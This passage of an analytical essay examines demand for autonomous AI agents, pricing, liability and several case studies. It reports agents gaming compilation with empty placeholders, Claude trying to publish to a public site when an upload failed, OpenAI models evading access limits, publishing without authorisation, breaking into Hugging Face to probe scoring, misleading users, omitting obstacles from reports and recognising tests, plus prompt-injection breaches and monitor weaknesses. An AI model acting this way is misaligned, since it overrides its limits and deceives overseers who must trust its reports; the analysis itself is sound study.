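The more autonomous types of product therefore tend to have less published safety information. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories, even though it can do a great deal on its own. Perplexity's browser agent Comet was among the most autonomous, and Staufer and colleagues found no sandboxing, agent-specific safety evaluation or outside testing for it.

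Controls that a user would notice were better documented. Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously had none. On some business platforms, customers cannot stop one agent without stopping all of them. Nine products had documented sandboxing, and nine had no documented guardrails.

Undocumented safeguards may still exist, since Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products and only four companies sent substantive corrections. HubSpot's business agents, for example, mostly work inside the customer's own databases, which limits the damage they can do whatever the company publishes. But buyers can't choose the safer of two products if neither seller describes its safeguards. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the index, had already found ample information on what agents could do but little on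 how developers managed the risks. If customers had badly wanted this information, more sellers would probably have supplied it by the end of 2025, when the second edition stopped collecting products.

The index can't show how much of the market wants autonomy, because it only included products that had some. Products had to be able to pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money", but in practice three consecutive tool calls without step-by-step instructions were enough to meet this condition. The index also left out agents built for a single field, which are probably the most bounded ones on sale.

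### OpenClaw and the always-on assistant

OpenClaw became hugely popular in early 2026, and its popularity is the nearest thing to spontaneous demand for an agent that keeps running on its owner's behalf. The open-source software connects a language model of the owner's choice to tools and accounts, and people used it as a personal assistant for tasks such as sorting email and managing a calendar. An independent developer, Peter Steinberger, built it, so its popularity owed little to a large company's marketing.

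Large companies soon moved in the same direction. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* that Perplexity introduced Computer in late February, Microsoft launched a similar product called Copilot Tasks, and OpenAI hired Steinberger. OpenClaw probably sped up these products more than it inspired them. Computer coordinates 19 AI models, and Perplexity probably did not design it from scratch in a few weeks.

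Giving OpenClaw broad access with few checks also caused problems for its users. Some reported that it deleted email accounts and other data. Others suffered data breaches after *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The deletions could have been mistakes, and an agent that obeys a hidden instruction is pursuing the attacker's goal, so neither problem is evidence that the agent had goals of its own.

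Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, called OpenClaw "a magical experience" but said that people shouldn't all run it unchecked on their own machines. He told Kahn that OpenAI wanted to offer an always-on personal agent with better security. OpenAI thus responded to the failures by planning more safeguards while keeping the constant availability that had made OpenClaw popular.

This is decent evidence that many people want an assistant that doesn't wait to be asked. It is weaker evidence of demand for longer tasks, since each errand may be short. It is also little evidence about firms, because OpenClaw's early users were enthusiasts who mostly risked their own data, and a firm that gives an agent its customers' email has more to lose. The number of people still running OpenClaw six months later would be a better measure of demand than the initial excitement.

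### How pricing affects the length of a run

A seller that charges by the token gets paid for failed work as well as successful work, so up to a point it earns more when its customers check too rarely. In the earlier calculation, an agent that fails at one step in 1,000 was cheapest to run with a check every 95 steps. If the seller collects the $1 per step, it earns about $1.10 per good step at that interval, including the steps the agent has to redo. With a check only every 311 steps, the seller earns about $1.37, or 24% more, while the buyer's total cost rises from $1.22 to $1.41.

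A fixed monthly price per user, or *seat*, has the opposite effect. Each extra hour of work uses computing power that the seller pays for, and it brings in no extra revenue unless heavy users hit a limit and move to a more expensive plan. The seller wants the agent to be useful enough that the customer renews, but without running for many hours.

A seller that charges for each completed result bears the cost of failed attempts, so it has a reason to catch errors early and to have the customer check the work for free. It also gains from defining success loosely, such as counting a complaint as resolved when the person complaining gives up. This kind of pricing suits bounded tasks best, because a goal like improving cash flow has no clear end point. For such a goal, the seller would probably have to take a share of the gains.

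According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, with subscriptions adding to it. But a wish to sell more tokens doesn't explain the company's decisions about auto mode very well. Anthropic first made auto mode the default on subscription plans, where longer runs can cost it money, and left it optional for customers who buy access through the API. It also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra tokens, which removed a small financial reason to turn the classifier off. Caution could explain why subscribers came first, since large customers wanted time to review the change and Anthropic planned to extend the default to them later.

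Competition also limits how much wasted work a seller can charge for. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Customers would then need to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before. Anthropic evidently expects the lower cost per task to attract enough new work to make up the difference, or fears losing customers to a cheaper rival.

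### Whether autonomy explains the revenue

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude for software and office work. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. They clearly want more AI work, but the increase could have come from more users, more small jobs, more expensive models or longer runs. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these include rival developers training their models on Claude's answers.

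New models seem to have a large effect on demand. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, weekly Codex users more than tripled within about a month, and the tokens Codex processed grew fivefold. Tokens per user therefore rose by at most two-thirds, and most of the growth came from new users. They may have joined because the model made fewer mistakes, could work for longer, or received publicity.

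Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 150% from the first quarter to the second, but by 45% in the third. Auto mode became the default halfway through the third quarter, and only for subscribers, so the slower growth doesn't show that autonomy failed to sell. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to Claude models that compared less well with their rivals. This suggests that buyers care more about a model's quality than about how seldom it asks for permission.

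Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. These customers chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive already, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

Interviews with customers suggest that much of the demand is for bounded work. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* summarises, in Japanese, interviews with 58 businesses, from dental practices to hedge funds, that Anthropic published in November 2026. The businesses more often valued AI for getting more work done or improving a service than for cutting costs. Of 100 internal programs they had built with AI, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced existing software. Some of these programs may call an AI model, but many probably follow fixed steps. If an agent spends an afternoon writing a program to match invoices,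 the firm may then have less need for an agent to match them.

### Developers as their own customers

Developers use agents far more heavily than most of their customers do. Rijo reports that employees of enterprise customers who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on Claude on average. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, or about $12,600 in a month of 21 working days. That is about 170 times as much, though comparing a median with a mean is rough. Part of the reason is that OpenAI pays only what the computing power costs it. Its researchers also know exactly what to ask for and can test much of the result, and faster research is worth more to OpenAI than faster paperwork is to most firms.

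OpenAI says its agents work 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

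Anthropic similarly says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* On the scale Anthropic used, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The next level requires the AI to find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without human involvement, and Anthropic said Claude had not reached this in any area it measured. The company did the rating itself, using internal records such as Slack messages, so the 26% is an estimate by an interested party.

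Anthropic supervises its internal agents mostly through automated systems. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. A monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Another system reads records of the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, to people. This could be enough if the filters rank the records well, but the number of blocks doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

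At Anthropic, employees' attention is nonetheless the scarce resource. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. By August these agents were logging six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. If those hours include the waiting, the agents did only about 1.2 hours of work for each human hour. One engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Code review had also become a bottleneck, which Anthropic compared to Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

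Some of the waiting may just be finished sessions that nobody closed. But a company whose staff can't keep up with their agents has a reason to build agents that need less direction, whatever its customers want. This is Gwern's argument about human bottlenecks, and it fits AI research better than most businesses, where an hour's delay often matters little.

So far, however, developers seem to have gained mostly from assistance. METR worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with about 80% of the acceleration due to using AI in research and development. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, though autonomous contributions might soon matter more. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed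 from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If the estimate is roughly right, supervised agents can already be very valuable to a developer.

### Building agents that most customers don't want

Developers would probably go on building long-horizon agents even if most of their customers wanted bounded ones, because they want to use such agents for their own AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says the system would work under human supervision, but Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That is much closer to an open-ended goal than the tasks payables departments want agents to do. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning that AI would develop better AI, and the company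 warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A prospectus is meant to attract investors as well as warn them, so it may overstate how much the company depends on this plan.

AI developers can fund research agents with revenue from any product, whether a customer buys invoice matching or an agent that runs its whole finance department. Investors provide additional money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi, so it could follow its own preferences for some time. It can't ignore customers indefinitely, because it has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. Customers will have to buy a great deal from it, but they need not buy autonomous agents.

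Abilities developed for research also end up in ordinary products. Sottiaux says very little in Codex is specific to coding, and OpenAI plans to sell it as a standard agent for other office work. A cautious buyer can switch off automatic approval but can't remove tendencies the model acquired in training. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed at its own offices, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier blocked it. Claude was doing a bounded task, yet it treated the failed upload as an obstacle to get around, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. A model trained on longer research tasks might well show more of this persistence on a customer's short tasks.

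A developer could avoid that by keeping its research agents in-house and selling more limited ones. Customers' preferences would then restrain the products on sale but not the most autonomous systems, so the developer itself would have to restrain those. It has some reason to, because it bears much of the damage when its own agents misbehave. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after such an incident.

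For now, developers' own use of agents is good evidence of demand for longer tasks and fewer approvals, but weaker evidence of demand for open-ended goals. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote for researchers between January and August 2026. That share probably understates the agents' influence, because a decision about what to study next takes far fewer words than the code to study it.

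## Cases in which agents were given more autonomy or had it withdrawn

Only a few public cases show what happened after an organisation changed how much freedom it gave an automated system. They include OpenAI's pauses in 2026, Bun's software port, driverless taxis and Klarna's customer service. For each case, it helps to ask what the organisation delegated, who checked the work, what the work earned or cost, and what the organisation did afterwards.

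### A million lines of code and one engineer

Bun runs software written in JavaScript, and Claude Code depends on it. Until 2026 most of Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Forgetting to do this, or doing it twice, had caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes or catches them before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he had Claude agents translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

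The task was huge but strictly bounded, because the new program had to behave like the old one. Bun already had a test suite of more than a million checks that worked regardless of the program's language. Sumner spent about three hours agreeing on translation rules with Claude, had other agents look for faults in them, and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also presents this preparation as the first step of the method. Sumner then ran about 50 workflows. In a typical one, one agent did a piece of work, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

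Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year. At 2,000 working hours per engineer, that is roughly four hours per file. The agents' work was therefore more like thousands of jobs, each taking an engineer an afternoon or less, than one three-year job, although fitting the pieces together was also hard. The first attempt to compile the result produced about 16,000 errors, which the workflow also divided among the agents.

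Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began to undo one another's unsaved work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions containing errors with empty placeholders, which let the code compile without fixing the errors. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. The test suite would presumably have exposed the placeholders anyway, but only after more wasted work.

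He couldn't have read all the code, since a million lines at 500 an hour would take 2,000 hours, or a working year. He compared some of it with the original, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. At least 19 faults got through, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which is easy to miss in a side-by-side comparison. The new version had also fixed 128 old bugs by July.

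The agents' work before the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. If Sumner's time is worth $2,000 a day, 11 days of it cost $22,000, less than a seventh of the AI bill. Removing him would have saved little and put the money spent on the agents at risk. He didn't delay the agents much either, because they kept working while he read. A firm can therefore let many agents work for days on one large job and still have little financial reason to remove the supervisor.

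After the merge, the team put the new version through 11 rounds of AI security review before giving it a numbered release. The team also set up a program that feeds Bun unusual input around the clock and passes any faults to Claude, which proposes fixes. This gave Claude an ongoing role, but people review each fix.

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. Most other details come only from Sumner. He used a model that wasn't yet on sale, and Anthropic featured his story at one of its own events, which it probably wouldn't have done if the port had failed after 11 days.

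### Taxis without drivers

A safety driver can supervise only one car at a time, compared with Sumner's 64 agents. The driver's wage is a large part of the cost of a taxi trip, so self-driving taxis make little commercial sense while they still need a safety driver. In 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began carrying the public with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, later ran a similar service in San Francisco.

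These companies removed the person who could intervene instantly, but they kept the cars' goal narrow. The passenger chooses the destination and the company decides where the cars may go. Neither company gave its cars the discretion to maximise revenue, which might have led them to take longer routes or avoid poor neighbourhoods. When a Waymo car's software can't interpret a scene with confidence, it can send a question to remote staff, who answer while the software keeps control of the car.

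Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, one helper could serve about 33 cars if no two ever needed help at once. The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car. That is still fewer than the four or so full-time drivers needed to keep a taxi running around the clock.

Requests for help sometimes coincide. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working lights, but some asked for human confirmation first, and the backlog of requests left cars standing in the road. Waymo suspended the service. Because the human checks had contributed to the failure, it then reduced them by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

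Cruise's cars, by contrast, lost autonomy after a crash. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended the company's driverless permit, and officials accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars everywhere and later returned to a few cities with people at the wheel. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the technology into driver assistance for private cars, which the customer supervises.

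Waymo kept expanding throughout. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's profits, so it's unclear whether the service covers its costs yet. But Waymo shows that a company can permanently remove the human supervisor from a reliable enough system without giving that system a broader goal.

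### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. The assistant dealt with matters such as refunds and payments, and customers could still ask for a person. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, satisfied customers as well as human staff did, and would add $40 million to profits that year.

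In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, starting with a small pilot with flexible remote work, so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna's AI assistant kept most of its work after the company changed its mind about how much to automate, although many commentators treated the change as proof that the AI had failed. In November 2025 Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. The company now presented human service as something worth paying for.

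The original figures show how a firm might make this mistake. At 2.3 million conversations a month, a gain of $40 million a year would be about $1.45 per conversation. If one conversation in 100 lost Klarna a customer worth $145 in future profit, the gain would disappear. An accounts department sees the lower wage bill immediately, but it may take a year to notice that customers are leaving, and longer to work out why. Average satisfaction can also stay high while a few people with complicated problems get much worse service.

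Klarna had reasons to exaggerate first the benefits of AI and then its limits. In 2024 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors liked to hear about savings from AI. By 2025 it wanted customers to believe that it valued human contact. Nobody outside the company has compared customers served by the assistant with similar customers served by a person.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's cases involve more capable systems than Klarna's assistant. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI research model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, so OpenAI had good reason to want staff to use it. In limited internal use, however, it often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

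In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, but the test's public instructions asked for a submission on an open website. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, then published its result without authorisation. Earlier models had given up at that stage. Other participants benefited from the published method and used it in their own work, and six later records cite it.

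The test's own instructions told the model to publish, but it broke a limit on how it could do so. It may have done this partly because it forgot the limit. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and training this model to remember them helped it behave as intended for longer. An agent that forgets an instruction needs a different remedy from one that remembers it and ignores it. This model also ignored restrictions knowingly, and in another case it stated openly that it was working around a control.

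OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows the whole run, because a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only ones that it judged to be low severity. One of these was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop, which did no harm only because it timed out. The command might have been judged more severe if the machine had also been running important work, such as a company's month-end accounts.

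On 20 July OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention by one model in internal use since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, it found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, earlier that month during a separate test of hacking ability. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

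Of all these cases, the break-in comes closest to an agent pursuing goals that nobody assigned. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack certain systems, but not that company's, and hadn't asked them to investigate the scoring. But training rewards models for high scores, so an interest in how scoring works is a fairly direct result of training. It would still be alarming if agents in a payables department studied how the controller reviews their work instead of paying the bills correctly.

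According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run for longer. In September it released GPT-6 Astra with a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, the company updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Later that month, a research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

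### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, summarising the Wall Street Journal in Greek, describes the model as better than its predecessors at completing demanding work without human help. On that description, it was an improvement for buyers who want long tasks done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* lists two ways in which it was worse. It sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it sometimes carried on without checking with them, even using outside services when this could be risky.

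Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from becoming "lazy", or giving up when the work gets hard. GPT-6.1 was less lazy but overstepped its limits more. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a similar link between training for persistence and unwanted behaviour, and here OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off in a product it had meant to sell. But it may be possible to reduce this trade-off. For example, an accounting agent that can't find an invoice could search every folder it has permission to open and then ask for help, rather than giving up early or using someone else's password. Whether training can reliably produce this behaviour has to be tested.

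Cancelling the release was a commercial setback for OpenAI. The news came the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. OpenAI still hoped to build later models on the same base.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it did what people wanted, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An omission can be less serious than a false claim, but it resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It also makes review at the end of a long run less useful, because the reviewer may rely on the agent's account of what went wrong.

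The released model asks for human input selectively. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* explains that when it is unclear what the user wants, the model may propose a next step and wait. OpenAI tells developers how to make it continue on reasonable assumptions when its actions are reversible, and stop before destructive ones. Developers can also let it ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. That would reduce the time agents spend waiting without taking decisions away from people.

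### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This figure doesn't give an incident rate, because the report would also need to include how many jobs the agents did and how many separate incidents occurred, and one run could affect several organisations. OpenAI found these incidents through a broad review after the Hugging Face break-in, and a company that did no such review would have none to report.

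The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Sellers publicise their best results, as Anthropic did with Bun, while failures tend to come out when they hurt someone outside the company. A firm that drops an approval step without trouble, or quietly restores it after problems, appears in neither group. Waymo is an exception because the company counts its miles and American regulators require reports of crashes. Nobody keeps comparable records of how many invoices agents pay or how many of those payments go wrong.

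Test results can be stated as rates, but the test conditions are unlike those of paid work. OpenAI's 48% came from a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it will exceed its scope. Firms don't usually assign impossible tasks on purpose, and they normally use a product with its safeguards switched on, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in half of its customers' jobs. A hacking test is even less like ordinary use, since it rewards agents for getting past barriers meant to keep them out.

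The difference can also make tests too reassuring. OpenAI's long-running model passed the company's existing checks, then failed in internal use in ways those checks hadn't covered. Models can recognise that they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

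This unwanted behaviour is not direct evidence of what customers want. People pay for rides in Waymo's cars knowing that nobody is driving, so their payments are some evidence of demand for autonomy. No customer paid for the Hugging Face break-in, which was a product of OpenAI's training. Demand helps explain it only if that training was aimed at abilities that customers, or OpenAI's own researchers, were willing to pay for.

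### Two readings of OpenAI's failures

On one reading, competition produced systems that exceed their assignments. OpenAI trained models to persist because persistence makes them more useful, the models persisted past their limits, and after each pause the company went back to building and releasing stronger ones. On the other reading, OpenAI responded to the failures as one would hope. It was embarrassed, lost time and a product launch, and tightened its controls. What OpenAI had restored or released by December 2026 can support either reading.

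| What OpenAI withdrew | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | Before 20 July | Limited access, with monitoring of whole runs |
| Training of models intended for release | August | Resumed after two weeks; the largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| Training of its most capable models | Late September | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
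| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | No release; GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later |

The dates support the first reading, since the training pauses lasted days or weeks and GPT-6.1 had a successor within two months, but the terms on which OpenAI resumed support the second. An agent in training without internet access has less freedom than before, and a monitor that can halt a run is a stronger check than a list of forbidden actions. OpenAI also applied checks of this kind to GPT-6 Astra, which it sells. Fast Company Middle East reports that these checks can pause legitimate work as well as unauthorised activity, so OpenAI accepted some loss of convenience for paying customers.

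The two readings are also compatible, because they describe different stages. Competition can favour persistence while a developer is training a model, and failures can then lead to restrictions on how people use it. In that case, restrictions would keep returning as new models arrived, and it would matter whether each round left agents with more freedom than the last. OpenAI's record covers only a few months, too short a period to show this.

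The evidence is also mainly about how a developer responded, with much less about buyers. Surveyed firms became less willing to skip human review between July and August, but different firms answered each time. Better evidence would show whether customers left OpenAI after the incidents, or paid more for an agent that stayed within its limits. Cruise lost its taxi business because a regulator intervened and its owner then stopped funding it, not because passengers had compared safety records. Buyers and investors have more reason to compare safety records themselves where the law makes a firm bear the cost of such failures.

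A failure can lead developers to restrict an agent only if someone discovers the failure. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If agents get better at avoiding monitors, a developer may see fewer incidents and relax its controls even though the agents exceed their assignments as often as before.

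## Liability, insurance and legal duties of oversight

Whether a firm keeps a human check depends partly on how much of the loss from a mistake it would bear. In the earlier example, where a $10 approval guards against a $100,000 loss, an agent that errs once in 1,000 actions is worth checking only if the firm bears more than 10% of the loss. Making firms pay for the full loss can therefore stop a careless firm from undercutting a careful one, but it won't preserve human approval once agents err so rarely that approval costs more than the losses it prevents. A law that requires a person's involvement might preserve it, depending on what the person has to do.

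### Who pays for the mistake

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, although a page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

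The chatbot only gave advice, but a company could hardly expect more leniency for an agent it had authorised to issue refunds. However, the ruling has limited weight as a precedent because, as Business Law Today points out, it isn't a court decision. It also rested on negligence, so a company that had taken reasonable care might have won.

Liability on this scale gives a firm little reason to hire reviewers. If a chatbot made such a mistake once in 1,000 conversations and every affected customer recovered $651, the cost would be 65 cents per conversation. If only one in 20 of those customers claimed, the cost would be about three cents, far less than paying someone to read each reply. When Moffatt complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

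The EU has made it easier to claim for more serious harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Mondaq's *Product Liability Directive* notes that this includes software used over a network, which is how people use most AI agents. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts that presumption. Developers therefore have good reason to keep records of what their agents do.

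Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective agent must also compensate an injured person in full even if the firm using the agent failed to check its work. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from that firm. Courts do consider the manufacturer's instructions when deciding whether the product was defective.

But the directive does little for the payables department. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. A firm whose agent pays a forged invoice, or a small supplier whom the agent pays late, has to rely on other law or on contracts, in which software sellers usually cap their liability. The directive also targets manufacturers, and a firm that merely uses an agent isn't one unless it has substantially modified the product. It therefore gives developers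 much more reason to build safer agents than it gives their business customers to keep a clerk.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurance can weaken a firm's incentive to check an agent's work. If the premium is the same whether or not the firm checks, the insurer pays for the mistakes while the firm keeps the wages it saved by not checking. If the policy excludes those mistakes, the firm bears the loss and has more reason to check.

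In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a broad exclusion for general liability policies. A narrower form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, when it arises out of generative AI. The wording depends on what caused the injury and does not mention supervision, so a libellous post would presumably lose cover whether the AI published it alone or an editor approved it first. Other exclusions may depend more on autonomy. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) advises firms to look for new clauses that mention "autonomous decision-making"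 and to know where their own rules require human review.

Specialist insurers have begun to sell the cover that other insurers are withdrawing. Armilla AI (2026) offers policies that cover autonomous agents, with limits of up to $25 million per organisation. TPI Media Group quotes Armilla's head of policy, Phil Dawson, as saying that the whole intent of advanced AI is to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". Another company, AIUC, combines insurance with a safety standard and an audit that involves trying to make the agent fail. Fortune (2025) reports that premiums are lower for safer systems.

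The published conditions do not require a human to approve every action. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC's standard includes tests for unauthorised tool use and human review of flagged outputs. According to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers who advise firms on such cover, underwriters have begun to ask about acceptable-use policies, staff training and procedures for keeping a person involved. An individual policy could still require prior approval, and a firm with such a procedure may pay a lower premium.

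The size of the discount should depend on how good the reviewers are. In the example where each error costs $100,000, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a year and errs once in 1,000 causes an expected loss of $1 million, and approving every action costs $100,000. A reviewer who catches every error saves the insurer $1 million, while one who catches 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, saves $136,000. A questionnaire can show that a firm has a reviewer, but an insurer would need tests or claims records to know how many errors the reviewer catches.

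### Laws that require a person

The EU's AI Act requires oversight of systems it classes as *high-risk*. The class covers uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and depends much more on what a system is for than on how freely it works. Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter can be high-risk, while an agent that pays suppliers for months without supervision probably isn't. The Act does favour bounded tasks in one respect, because a system in a listed field can avoid the high-risk class if it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, unless it profiles people.

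The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy. The article requires confirmation before anyone acts only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

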